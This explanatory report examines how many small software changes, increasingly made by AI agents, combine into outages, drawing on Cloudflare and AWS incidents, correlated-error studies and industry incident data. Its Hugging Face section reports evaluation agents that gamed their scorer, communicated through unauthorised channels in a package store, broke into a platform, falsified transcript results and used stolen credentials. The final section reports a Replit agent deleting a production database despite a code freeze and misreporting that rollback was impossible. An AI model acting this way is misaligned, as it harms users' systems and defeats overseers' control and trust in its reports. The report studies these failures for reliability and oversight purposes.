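Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a security improvement. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers began to change permissions in a database system. Users could already read certain underlying tables, and the change let them also see the tables' descriptions. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), describes what followed.

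Every five minutes, a query to that database built a file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The file listed the features, or traits of a web request, that a machine-learning model uses to classify the request as coming from a program or a person. The query selected the columns of a table by name without specifying the database. Until that morning, column descriptions from only one database had been visible, so the query had always returned the right list. After the permissions change, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicates.

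The software that read the file had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so it normally needed, but the new file exceeded that limit. (Prince says the file doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple it.) The software could not handle a file that was too long, so it crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to many websites saw error pages. Cloudflare was also moving customers to a new version of this software. The old version did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could turn real people away.

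Each part had a sensible purpose. The permissions change made access easier to control, the limit saved memory, and Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. The weak point was an assumption in an old query, which nobody changed on the day of the outage. A reviewer who read every line of the permissions change would not have found that assumption. The reviewer would have needed to ask who else relied on the database's old behaviour, which can be difficult to answer in a large company.

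The combination was also hard to diagnose. The engineers were updating the database gradually, so only some runs of the query reached a part that had changed. Cloudflare's network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out. The company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The team suspected an attack at first and did not restore most traffic until 14:30, about three hours after the errors began.

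### Failures that outlast their trigger

Undoing the change that set off a failure does not always end the failure. AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after they disappeared. But customers of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, could not start new servers normally until 1:50 that afternoon.

EC2's control software holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each physical machine and has to keep renewing it. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired while DynamoDB was down in the first part of the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to set up a huge number of leases at once. This took so long that attempts timed out before finishing, and the software queued new attempts, which slowed everything further. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. They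 eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that ran the control software, which emptied the queues.

Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A metastable failure continues after its trigger is gone because something in the system, such as a growing queue or repeated requests, sustains it. The paper distinguishes stable systems, which recover from a disturbance by themselves, from vulnerable ones, which work normally until a disturbance pushes them into a failure they can't leave without help.

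Small changes can move a system from stable to vulnerable without any visible effect. Suppose the shop's payment service receives 50 requests a second and can handle 120. If a request gets no answer in time, the checkout retries it once. After a short interruption, the service may receive 100 requests a second, which is still within its capacity, so it works through the backlog and recovers.

Two teams now each cut the service's capacity by 10% to save money. After the first cut, it can handle 108 requests a second and would still recover from a short interruption. After the second, it can handle about 97. A short interruption raises demand to 100, so the queue grows and requests time out. The checkout sends them all again, which keeps demand at 100 long after the interruption has ended. The service can't recover until engineers turn away customers or switch off the repeated requests.

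In general, if the normal load is L, the capacity is C and the checkout repeats each failed request r times, the service copes with normal traffic when L is less than C. But it recovers from an interruption by itself only when

L × (1 + r) < C

A service that satisfies only the first condition is vulnerable. On an ordinary day, the shop's service uses barely half of its capacity even after both cuts, so each team has good evidence that its change was safe. The number of repeated requests matters just as much as capacity. Allowing a second repeat would raise demand after an interruption to 150, which would have the same effect as the cuts even at the original capacity of 120. A developer might well propose this to make payments more reliable.

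Microsoft and Cloudflare both had trouble of this kind. During the Microsoft 365 outage, engineers restarted gateway servers, but waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again as soon as they came back. The original defect was still there, so this was only partly a metastable failure. Cloudflare's case is clearer, though much smaller. After its engineers replaced the bad file, a backlog of login attempts, including many retries, slowed the company's customer control panel for about 50 minutes.

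### How common are interaction failures?

Four well-documented outages can show how changes combine, but not how often. Researchers have counted two overlapping kinds of failure. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They concluded that such failures caused at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. About 45% of the 22 cases had more than one trigger, so combinations seem to be common among them.

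*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang et al., 2023) studied cross-system interaction failures, in which systems may each behave as designed but don't work together correctly. It put 11 of 55 public incidents at large cloud providers (20%) in this category. It also examined 120 cases from widely used open-source systems that store and process data.

Neither study counted outages that needed two or more changes. Two systems can fail to work together from the first day, and a sudden rush of customers can trigger a metastable failure without any change. Both studies also relied heavily on incidents that companies chose to describe publicly, which tend to be large. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence about the minor incidents that make up most of a company's total. Interactions probably play a part in a substantial minority of severe cloud outages, but it seems nobody yet knows how many of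 those need a combination of changes.

Companies' own records may not settle this either, because, as at ING, they link an incident to a change only if someone has named that change. If the checkout's engineers had to name one change, they could choose the timeout or the connection pool, and either way the statistics would count a failure caused by interacting changes as one caused by a single change.

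People and conventional automation caused the outages in these studies and at Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare, so those outages are not evidence that AI agents make interaction failures more common. The expectation that they will is an inference from how the number of pairs of changes multiplies as agents make more changes.

AI agents might also cause fewer of these outages, because an agent can read far more code than a person before it proposes a change. An agent asked to make Cloudflare's permissions change might have searched for every query that read the affected tables and noticed the one that did not name its database. That would have prevented an outage that an ordinary review was unlikely to prevent. But an agent can search only the code it has access to, which would not include a conflicting change that another agent had started but not yet submitted.

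## Can changes by separate agents be linked without anyone noticing?

The longer timeout and the smaller connection pool came from separate teams and were unrelated until they interacted in production. Other changes are linked before release by how agents came to write them. These links are of four kinds, and a company that checks each change separately could miss any of them.

A shared flaw can link changes made by separate agents. Suppose all the shop's coding agents read the same instruction file, which wrongly lists the servers' time zone as Universal Time instead of London time. The two match all winter, so every change that relies on the file passes its tests. When the clocks go forward on the last Sunday in March, 40 services start misdating orders. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw produces several failures. The mistake could equally come from the model,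 if agents built on it all learned the same false fact in training.

Agents read and respond to what other agents leave in shared code, tickets and settings. For example, one agent might allow five retries as a stopgap, another might copy the number, and a third might find it in both places and assume it is the company standard. Human programmers copy each other in the same way.

Many companies let agents exchange messages through a system that records them, but agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody authorised.

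Separate changes can be linked because they serve one aim. A project often needs dozens of pull requests, which is fine if a person asked for it. But an agent, or a person directing one, could also deliberately spread harm across several changes that look harmless.

Only unauthorised communication and the deliberate pursuit of one aim require anything like intent. Shared flaws and copied traces are probably far more common, because they can arise whenever agents use the same model or work on the same code.

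### The same average, a much worse day

If a company makes 1,000 changes and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, it should expect one failure. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the changes share a flaw that would make 10% of them fail, and that otherwise none fail. The expected number of failures is still one, because 1% × 10% × 1,000 = 1.

| | Independent failures | One possible shared flaw |
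|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | about 1% |

The shared flaw makes ten or more failures roughly 90,000 times as likely. It also makes the company's record look better before the failures occur. Fifty such batches, or 50,000 changes, would have a 60% chance of passing without a failure. The company might then reasonably conclude that its changes almost never fail, even though the next batch would still have a 1% chance of producing about 100 failures.

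A hundred failures at once are usually worse than a hundred spread over years. The same few engineers have to deal with all of them, and a backup service may have the same flaw as the service it replaces. But engineers may need to diagnose a shared flaw only once, and can then use the same repair everywhere.

### Do separate programmers fail separately?

Engineers once hoped to prevent common-cause failures with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

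In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Given the individual failure rates, if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight versions failed together.

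About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults the researchers had analysed all appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If testing does this, the faults that reach production will be shared more often than the faults programmers originally make.

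Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program fails on 10% of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two particular programs would both fail on one input in a million. Because the same inputs are hard for both, they actually both fail on one in 10,000. The calculation is the same as for the shared flaw, with a hard input in place of a false instruction.

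The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

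That is a smaller excess than the students', but the published counts of matching pairs imply that 16 programs failed on exactly the same set of tests, whereas no more than eight of the students' programs ever failed together. The task asked about the smallest circle that contains three points. The most common mistake, found in many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different product helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same product failed on identical tests, compared with 55% of those from different products.

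Combining programs still helped. A majority vote among three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the worst groups of three failed 419 tests, probably the ones the large cluster got wrong together.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader study, which gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. The figure rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are also the conditions most likely to trigger a latent defect in production. Failures overlapped most among programs from the same model, and asking that model to reason step by step or to try something unconventional made almost no difference. A majority vote among five programs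 achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, or 24% when all five came from the same model.

Many of those models were small or already old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. It's less clear whether their remaining mistakes are more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models.

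Comparing models two at a time can also hide how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 maths problems, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). An estimate based on the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. In a test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all of them failed on the same five. These counts are small, but Chen also proved that the failure rates of pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three programs each fail half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independent programs would. With those rates, all three might fail together a quarter of the time, or never.

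Some evidence also favours AI-written code. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to a programming website years earlier. They measured how much less often a system failed when it ran two programs and failed only if both did. On one of the three problems, pairs of AI-written programs shared far fewer failures than pairs of human-written ones. On another, the human pairs did better among the most reliable programs. In most comparisons, the best pair combined an AI-written program with a human-written one. A company where both people and agents write code may therefore have some protection against shared flaws, which it would lose if agents wrote everything.

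Buying models from several suppliers protects less against shared errors than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' judgments, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. AI reviewers can also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the change.

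All these experiments gave many models the same problem, but a company's agents mostly do different jobs. A company therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how likely its next 1,000 changes are to share a flaw. Different jobs often contain the same small problem, though, such as converting a date or deciding when to retry a request, and I expect the models' shared mistakes to appear there.

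### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

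This was a cybersecurity evaluation, not routine maintenance. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on tasks that required breaking into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be used that way.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all installed software from the same package store. Before any agent had sent a message, some noticed traces of other agents' downloads there while looking for a way to cheat. These were usually agents with impossible tasks. On 8 July, one agent set up what became the main message board inside the store, using only the access that agents needed to install packages.

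By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Their aim was to trick the program that scored their work, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents divided the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest. All four links were probably present, since about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model.

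The numbers can't be applied to ordinary software work. These agents were told to attack software, many had no honest way to succeed, and all were trying to beat the same scorer. An agent updating a checkout page can finish its task and has much less to gain from contacting others. The communication channel is a more general concern, because software companies commonly use shared package stores, and the one these agents used was not designed to hide users' activity from each other. Researchers at OpenAI also told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May.

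### Records that would reveal a link

An ordinary change history shows which lines changed, when, and under whose account. That account may belong to a developer who used an agent, or to a bot whose name covers every agent in the company. To find links, engineers also need to know what produced the change:

| Record kept with each change | Link it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Model and instructions, with the exact version of each | A shared flaw |
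| Code, tickets and settings that the agent read | A response to another agent's traces |
| Messages and activity in shared stores | Unauthorised communication |
| The task, and the person or agent that set it | Several changes with one aim, or with no approved task |
| Components that the change touched | Places where linked changes could do harm together |

Suppose 12 of the company's 1,000 changes fail, and 100 of the 1,000 were made with a particular version of the instruction file. If the file made no difference, about 1.2 of the 12 failures should come from those 100 changes, and the chance of eight or more coming from them is less than one in 300,000. Engineers who compare hundreds of models, files and tasks will find some clusters by chance, but rarely one that strong.

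The records are most useful before the other failures happen. If someone notices in February that a service handles London time incorrectly, they could search for changes made with the same instructions and get a list of the other 39 services to check before the clocks change. Without the record, engineers would have to guess which services had the same problem.

Records can also rule out a suspected cause. Ron and colleagues recorded the agent product, model and language behind each program, which showed that the clusters of identical failures spanned all three languages and several products. Replacing one supplier's programs would therefore have left the circle mistake in others. For the same reason, a search by model name can miss a flaw, so engineers need to know which task and components were involved.

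The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard this work is when the records are huge and incomplete. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and reasoned, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, but relied heavily on other AI agents for the analysis, and those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. A short, searchable record of each change would be much easier to use than a full transcript.

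The record would also have to be one that the agent can't alter. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. In another case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description. The system that runs the agents should therefore write the record and store it where the agents can't change it, and engineers should check an agent's description of its own change.

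## Have failures increased since AI began making more of the changes?

Few companies publish records that would let outsiders compare agents' changes with people's. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and from customer averages published by firms that sell tools for building or measuring software. It suggests that many companies have more incidents in total than they did before AI tools spread. The evidence is less consistent about whether each change has become more likely to fail, and some of the most quoted numbers depend heavily on what the researchers divided by.

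### What people in the industry report

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses from technology professionals. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, meaning that teams delivered more changes in less time, and with higher instability, meaning that more deployments failed or needed unplanned repairs. DORA had previously linked AI to both slower delivery and instability. According to TechTarget, only the link with instability remained in 2025.

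DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating whether AI tools pay for themselves, ranks instability second among the effects in that survey, after individual effectiveness. The estimates are standardised, so they express each effect relative to how much respondents differ from one another. A company can't use them to predict how many more incidents it will have.

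A survey like this also can't show whether AI caused the failures. A hard deadline might lead a team both to start using AI and to skip tests, and AI use would then correlate with failures even if AI had caused none of them. The survey relies on respondents' own estimates of failures.

Respondents who used AI more tended to report both better code quality and more failed deployments. This could be because many of the problems start outside the code of each change. DORA suggests that the volume of AI-written code can overwhelm testing and manual review, and changes may also conflict with each other. But respondents may also judge their code more generously than their deployments.

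DORA expects the instability to fade as teams learn new habits and improve their testing. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. DORA's prediction is reasonable, but a single survey can't test it.

In the 2026 guide's worked example, a company makes 50 deployments a year and 5% of them fail. After adopting AI, it makes 56 deployments a year and 6% fail. Each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, so the company loses an extra $344,000 a year. DORA describes the results as a high-uncertainty estimate. It made up the inputs to show how its calculator works, so they aren't evidence that AI raised anyone's failure rate.

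Another widely shared number comes from *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which covered a report suggesting that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. This figure counts organisations that have had at least one such outage, so it rises with the number of changes even if each change is very safe. If each change had a 0.16% chance of failing, a tenth of the rate that the FCA found at British financial firms in 2019, a company that made 1,000 AI-written changes would have an 80% chance of at least one failure. The share will probably approach 100% whether AI-written code gets better or worse.

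### More incidents at 4,000 teams

The largest reported increase comes from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which uses about two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells software that collects data from code repositories, testing systems and incident trackers, so it could count events instead of relying on people's memory. As teams went from low to high AI use, monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%.

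The second number is the rise in incidents per merged pull request. If a team had one incident for every 100 merged pull requests, a rise of 242.7% would bring the rate to about 3.4 per 100. This doesn't mean that the team's total number of incidents more than tripled, although Faros wrote at one point that incidents had tripled.

For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI adoption with the two quarters of highest adoption. Adoption mostly grew over time, so this is close to a before-and-after comparison. Comparing a team with itself avoids the problem that some companies have always had more incidents than others. But over two years, a team may also have gained customers, taken over an old system or started to log small incidents that it used to ignore. A comparison with similar teams whose AI use stayed low over the same period would help separate these causes from the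 effects of AI, but Faros's method did not include one.

Faros also published only the metrics that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, a rule that favours large changes over small ones. A metric needed data from just six companies to qualify, so the incident figures may come from far fewer than 4,000 teams. Faros has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the kind of monitoring that would reveal the problem. The counts could still be right, but these are reasons to want independent confirmation.

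The Faros data provide little evidence about autonomous changes, because agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests without a person starting the work. Faros mostly measured developers using AI to write code and then submitting it themselves.

Faros's incident figures also don't fit together. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, 57.9% more incidents would mean only about 36% more incidents per pull request (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36). Faros reported a much larger increase per pull request and does not explain the difference. Its bug figures are more consistent. Faros found 54% more bugs per developer, which implies about 33% more per pull request, close to the 28.7% it reported.

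Averaging percentages across teams could produce a gap like this. Suppose two teams each merge 100 pull requests and have 10 incidents a month. Later, each has 16 incidents, but the first team merges only 20 pull requests while the second merges 212. Incidents per pull request have risen by 700% for the first team and fallen by about 25% for the second, so the average change is an increase of 338%. But the two teams combined have 60% more incidents and 16% more pull requests, so their overall rate of incidents per pull request has risen by only 38%. Faros may also have used different sets of teams for the two incident metrics. Until it publishes more detail, the 57.9% is the safer number to quote.

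Some writers have credited the two incident figures, which Faros measured, to a better-known source. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) attributes both to DORA's 2026 guide and sets them beside 5% and 6%, two figures from DORA's calculator that nobody measured. A reader would reasonably conclude that Google had measured all four.

### The same incidents, divided in different ways

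Faros published enough other numbers to show how much the choice of ratio matters. The table divides the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents by the growth in several kinds of output. The results are rough because the calculation assumes the number of developers stayed the same and uses averages that may come from different teams.

| Incidents per | Change in the amount of output | Change in incidents per unit |
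|---|---|---|
| Month | – | +58% |
| Deployment | −12% | +79% |
| Merged pull request | +16% | +36% |
| Completed task | +34% | +18% |
| Completed epic (a large feature) | +66% | −5% |
| Line of code changed | +76% | −10% |

So the same teams could report that incidents were up by more than half, or that they were slightly down for each large feature finished. Customers experience the monthly total, regardless of how many changes the company made. A reviewer deciding how carefully to read a pull request needs the failure rate per pull request, while a manager deciding whether AI is worth its cost needs the number of failures per piece of useful work.

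Useful work is the hardest of these to count. A team can start calling smaller jobs epics, and lines of code are a poor measure of anything customers want. Faros found that the ratio of lines deleted to lines added was 9.6 times as high after teams adopted AI. Developers may have been replacing AI-written code that proved inadequate, or they may finally have had time to remove old systems. Faros acknowledges that it can't tell which from its data.

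Incidents per line fell, while the average pull request grew by 51.3%. If risk is roughly proportional to size, larger pull requests could account for the entire rise in incidents per pull request. Faros says it intends to test this in a future edition. Users would still experience the extra incidents, but the remedy would be different. Teams would need to change less code or release it in pieces that are easier to check and undo, and a better model might not help much.

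Commits are an especially misleading unit for measuring failure rates. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion of them in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). If a company's commits grew fivefold and its incidents doubled, its incidents per commit would fall by 60%.

### Failure rates that did not all rise

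Two other firms with data from many customers have found less consistent deterioration. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 engineering organisations in the second quarter of 2026, with trends from the third quarter of 2025. Like Faros, DX sells software for measuring developers' work, and organisations that choose to pay for this may be better run than most.

DX calculates each company's change failure rate from rollbacks and failed releases. In *AI in engineering* (2026), a discussion of the results, DX's deputy chief technology officer, Justin Reock, said the rate had risen at some companies and fallen at others. The largest increases had grown from about two percentage points to three, compared with an industry benchmark of 4%. Brian Houck, a scientist at DX, concluded that AI as a whole neither raises nor lowers failure rates, and that much depends on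 how a company uses it.

It is unclear how common the large swings are. Reock called the companies with them outliers, but DX wrote elsewhere that "many organizations" had reached plus or minus three points. Chance could explain part of the spread. If a company has 100 deployments a quarter and a true failure rate of 4%, its measured rate would move by three points or more about a third of the time, because that takes only three more or three fewer failures. A company with thousands of deployments would have much smaller swings. But chance does not easily explain why the spread widened, since more deployments should make the measured rates steadier.

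A stable failure rate still means more failures if deployments increase. Refactoring's *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* reports that the median engineer in DX's data went from 1.42 merged pull requests a week to 1.94 over four quarters, a rise of 37%. If deployments grew as much, a company whose failure rate stayed at 4% would have 37% more failures, and one whose rate rose from 4% to 7% would have 2.4 times as many as before. To keep the number of failures the same, a company would have to cut its rate from 4% to about 2.9%.

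DX's results count against the idea that AI-written changes are several times as likely to fail as human-written ones. AI's share of the code rose from 24% at the end of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026. If 4% of human-written changes failed and 12% of AI-written ones did, and AI's share of changes matched its share of code, the overall failure rate would have risen from 5.9% to 8.2% in six months. An effect that large should have raised failure rates at most companies, and DX did not find such a pattern. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed among the differences between companies.

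DX stopped comparing developers who use AI with those who don't because over 90% now use it, according to its report *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026). In DX's surveys, developers' ratings of how easily they could understand and modify code improved by 3.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but their confidence that a change wouldn't break something in production fell by 6.1%. DX had previously found that the two tended to go together. Developers may have noticed a real danger before it appeared in the failure rates, or they may feel less sure of code they didn't write.

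CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software teams and tracks how often runs on the main branch, the main copy of the code, pass. In February, CircleCI (2026) reported that this success rate had fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years, from the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024. The typical team also took 72 minutes to repair a broken main branch, 13% longer than a year earlier. In July, CircleCI reported a success rate of 76.7%, so the share of failed runs had dropped by a fifth since the February report.

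The recovery appears to have lasted. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an article in CircleCI's newsletter, uses more than 22 million runs from August 2026. It reports that success rates had recovered from the five-year low and that teams were repairing broken main branches sooner. If DX's customers are typical, AI's share of the code was growing quickly for much of this time, so that share can rise without more builds breaking. The recovery also fits DORA's prediction that teams would adapt.

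A broken build normally stops a faulty version before users see it, so it isn't an incident. The success rate also depends on both the code and the tests. It can fall because the tests are catching more faults, or rise because they have become weaker. CircleCI found that teams were running more checks than before, which makes weaker tests a less likely explanation for the recovery. But the rate still misses faults that the tests don't catch, and both checkout edits would have counted as successes.

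CircleCI's averages also cover very different kinds of work. Bowley pointed out in *More code, less delivery* that runs by the top 5% of teams in the February report lasted six seconds on average. That is hardly long enough to build and test a substantial program, so some of those runs probably did very little.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement with Faros. Its analysis dates from March 2026, near the low point in CircleCI's data, while DX's latest figures run to June and CircleCI's to August. Models and working habits changed in those months, and some of the damage Faros found may have been temporary.

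The firms disagree more directly about which companies are affected. Faros found the same deterioration at companies with strong engineering practices as at weaker ones, and presented this as a counterpoint to DORA's view that AI amplifies a company's existing strengths and weaknesses. The widening spread in failure rates that DX found is closer to DORA's view, but DX did not show that the companies with falling failure rates were the ones with better practices, so the question is still open. If Faros is right, good testing and quick recovery offer less protection than engineers generally assume.

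### How much did the number of changes grow?

Whether 58% more incidents is a lot depends on how many more changes reached production, and the sources differ even more on that. GitHub's pull requests nearly doubled, if not more, between March and September 2026. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports similar growth at Spotify, which responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks.

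Other companies have written much more code without releasing much more of it. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that the median team's activity on feature branches, the separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes, rose by 15% in a year while activity on the main branch fell by 7%. Between the first quarter and August, the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day grew by 40%, compared with 17% for the main branch. The median main-branch workflow ran only about 1.7 times a day. Deployments fell by about 12% at the minority of Faros's customers that recorded them.

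According to Houck, the National Bureau of Economic Research study *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found that very little AI-written code is deployed. If so, companies that compare their incidents with the amount of code they generate will underestimate the failure rate of the changes that reach users. If a company's incidents rose 58% while its deployments stayed flat, its releases have become riskier, perhaps because each one contains more code. If its deployments had also risen 58%, the number of incidents per release would be unchanged.

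### Agents' changes in public projects

In public projects, researchers can often tell which pull requests came from an agent and examine the code, which they can't do with the firms' averages. The results so far are fairly favourable to agents. One comparison found that their changes were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for breaking changes, which remove or alter something that other code relies on. For example, renaming a function breaks any program that still uses the old name. Agents made fewer breaking changes than people overall, with a rate of 3.45%. But their rate was 6.72% when refactoring code (reorganising it without intending to change what it does) and 9.35% for chores such as updating libraries and build settings. Maintenance alters code that is already in use, whereas a new feature usually has no other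 code depending on it yet.

This matters for cumulative risk because companies are likely to give agents large numbers of chores. Chores are tedious and seem safe, and there is always a backlog of them. A company that judged its agents by their overall rate could underestimate the risk of assigning them this work.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined the quality of merged code using a tool that scans for known kinds of problem. Some agents' bug fixes introduced more problems than others', but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much code each agent had changed. Faros has not yet made this adjustment. The study also found that a successful merge was not a reliable sign of good code.

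These results are consistent with the rise in incidents at Faros's customers. If agents took over all of a company's changes and made twice as many as people had, the company would have 80% more failures even if each change were 10% less likely to fail.

A bug in a public project also doesn't always cause an incident. Many of these projects are libraries or tools that don't run a live service, and a breaking change in a library harms nobody until another team installs the new version. Some breaking changes are deliberate, and the maintainers warn users about them. The scans can also miss the failures that matter most to a live service, such as the checkout running out of connections, because those depend on traffic and on settings outside the code. Results from public projects are therefore better evidence about the quality of individual changes than about outages.

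### Separating volume from quality

If a company knows how many changes reached production in two periods and how many failed, it can split the growth in failures into two parts. The number of failures is N × p, so

failures after ÷ failures before = (N after ÷ N before) × (p after ÷ p before)

In DORA's invented example, deployments grew by a factor of 1.12 and the failure rate by a factor of 1.20, so failures grew by a factor of 1.34. Few of the published figures allow this calculation, because they give the growth in incidents without the number of production changes over the same period, or a failure rate without the number of changes used to calculate it.

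A change in p may also reflect a change in the mix of work. Suppose that 1% of new features and 4% of maintenance changes cause a failure, whoever makes them. If maintenance grows from 20% of all changes to 50%, the overall failure rate rises from 1.6% to 2.5%, even though nobody's work has become worse. To rule this out, a company would have to record the type and size of each change, whether an agent or a person wrote it, and the severity of any incident. It would also have to keep monitoring for months to catch latent defects like Microsoft's.

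The most convincing way to compare agents with people would be to assign suitable jobs to them at random, so that agents don't get all the easy work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 6%, at the usual significance level, a company would need about 8,000 changes by agents and 8,000 by people. A bank the size of ING, with 175,000 changes in a year, could collect that many, but a team with 50 deployments a year would have far too few to detect the difference from its own records.

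Even that experiment would measure only part of the cumulative risk. If agents made so many changes that people's changes conflicted with them, people's changes would fail more often too. Both groups could then fail equally often, and the comparison would show no effect from the agents. To measure the effect of volume, a company would have to choose services that share little with each other and vary the number of changes to each service as a whole, for months at a time. It would then have to count every incident in each service, including those nobody could trace to a particular change.

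## Which outages have been linked to AI-made changes, and was accumulation the cause?

Enough detail is public to reconstruct four incidents linked to AI tools. In three of them, an agent apparently took one destructive action. No public postmortem up to early December 2026 seems to describe an outage caused by an accumulation of small AI-made changes, but companies publish too little to settle whether one has happened.

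### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software from plain-language instructions, deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was nine days into the project. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

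The agent had the access it needed because the app used a single database for both development and live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction that the platform did not enforce. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data.

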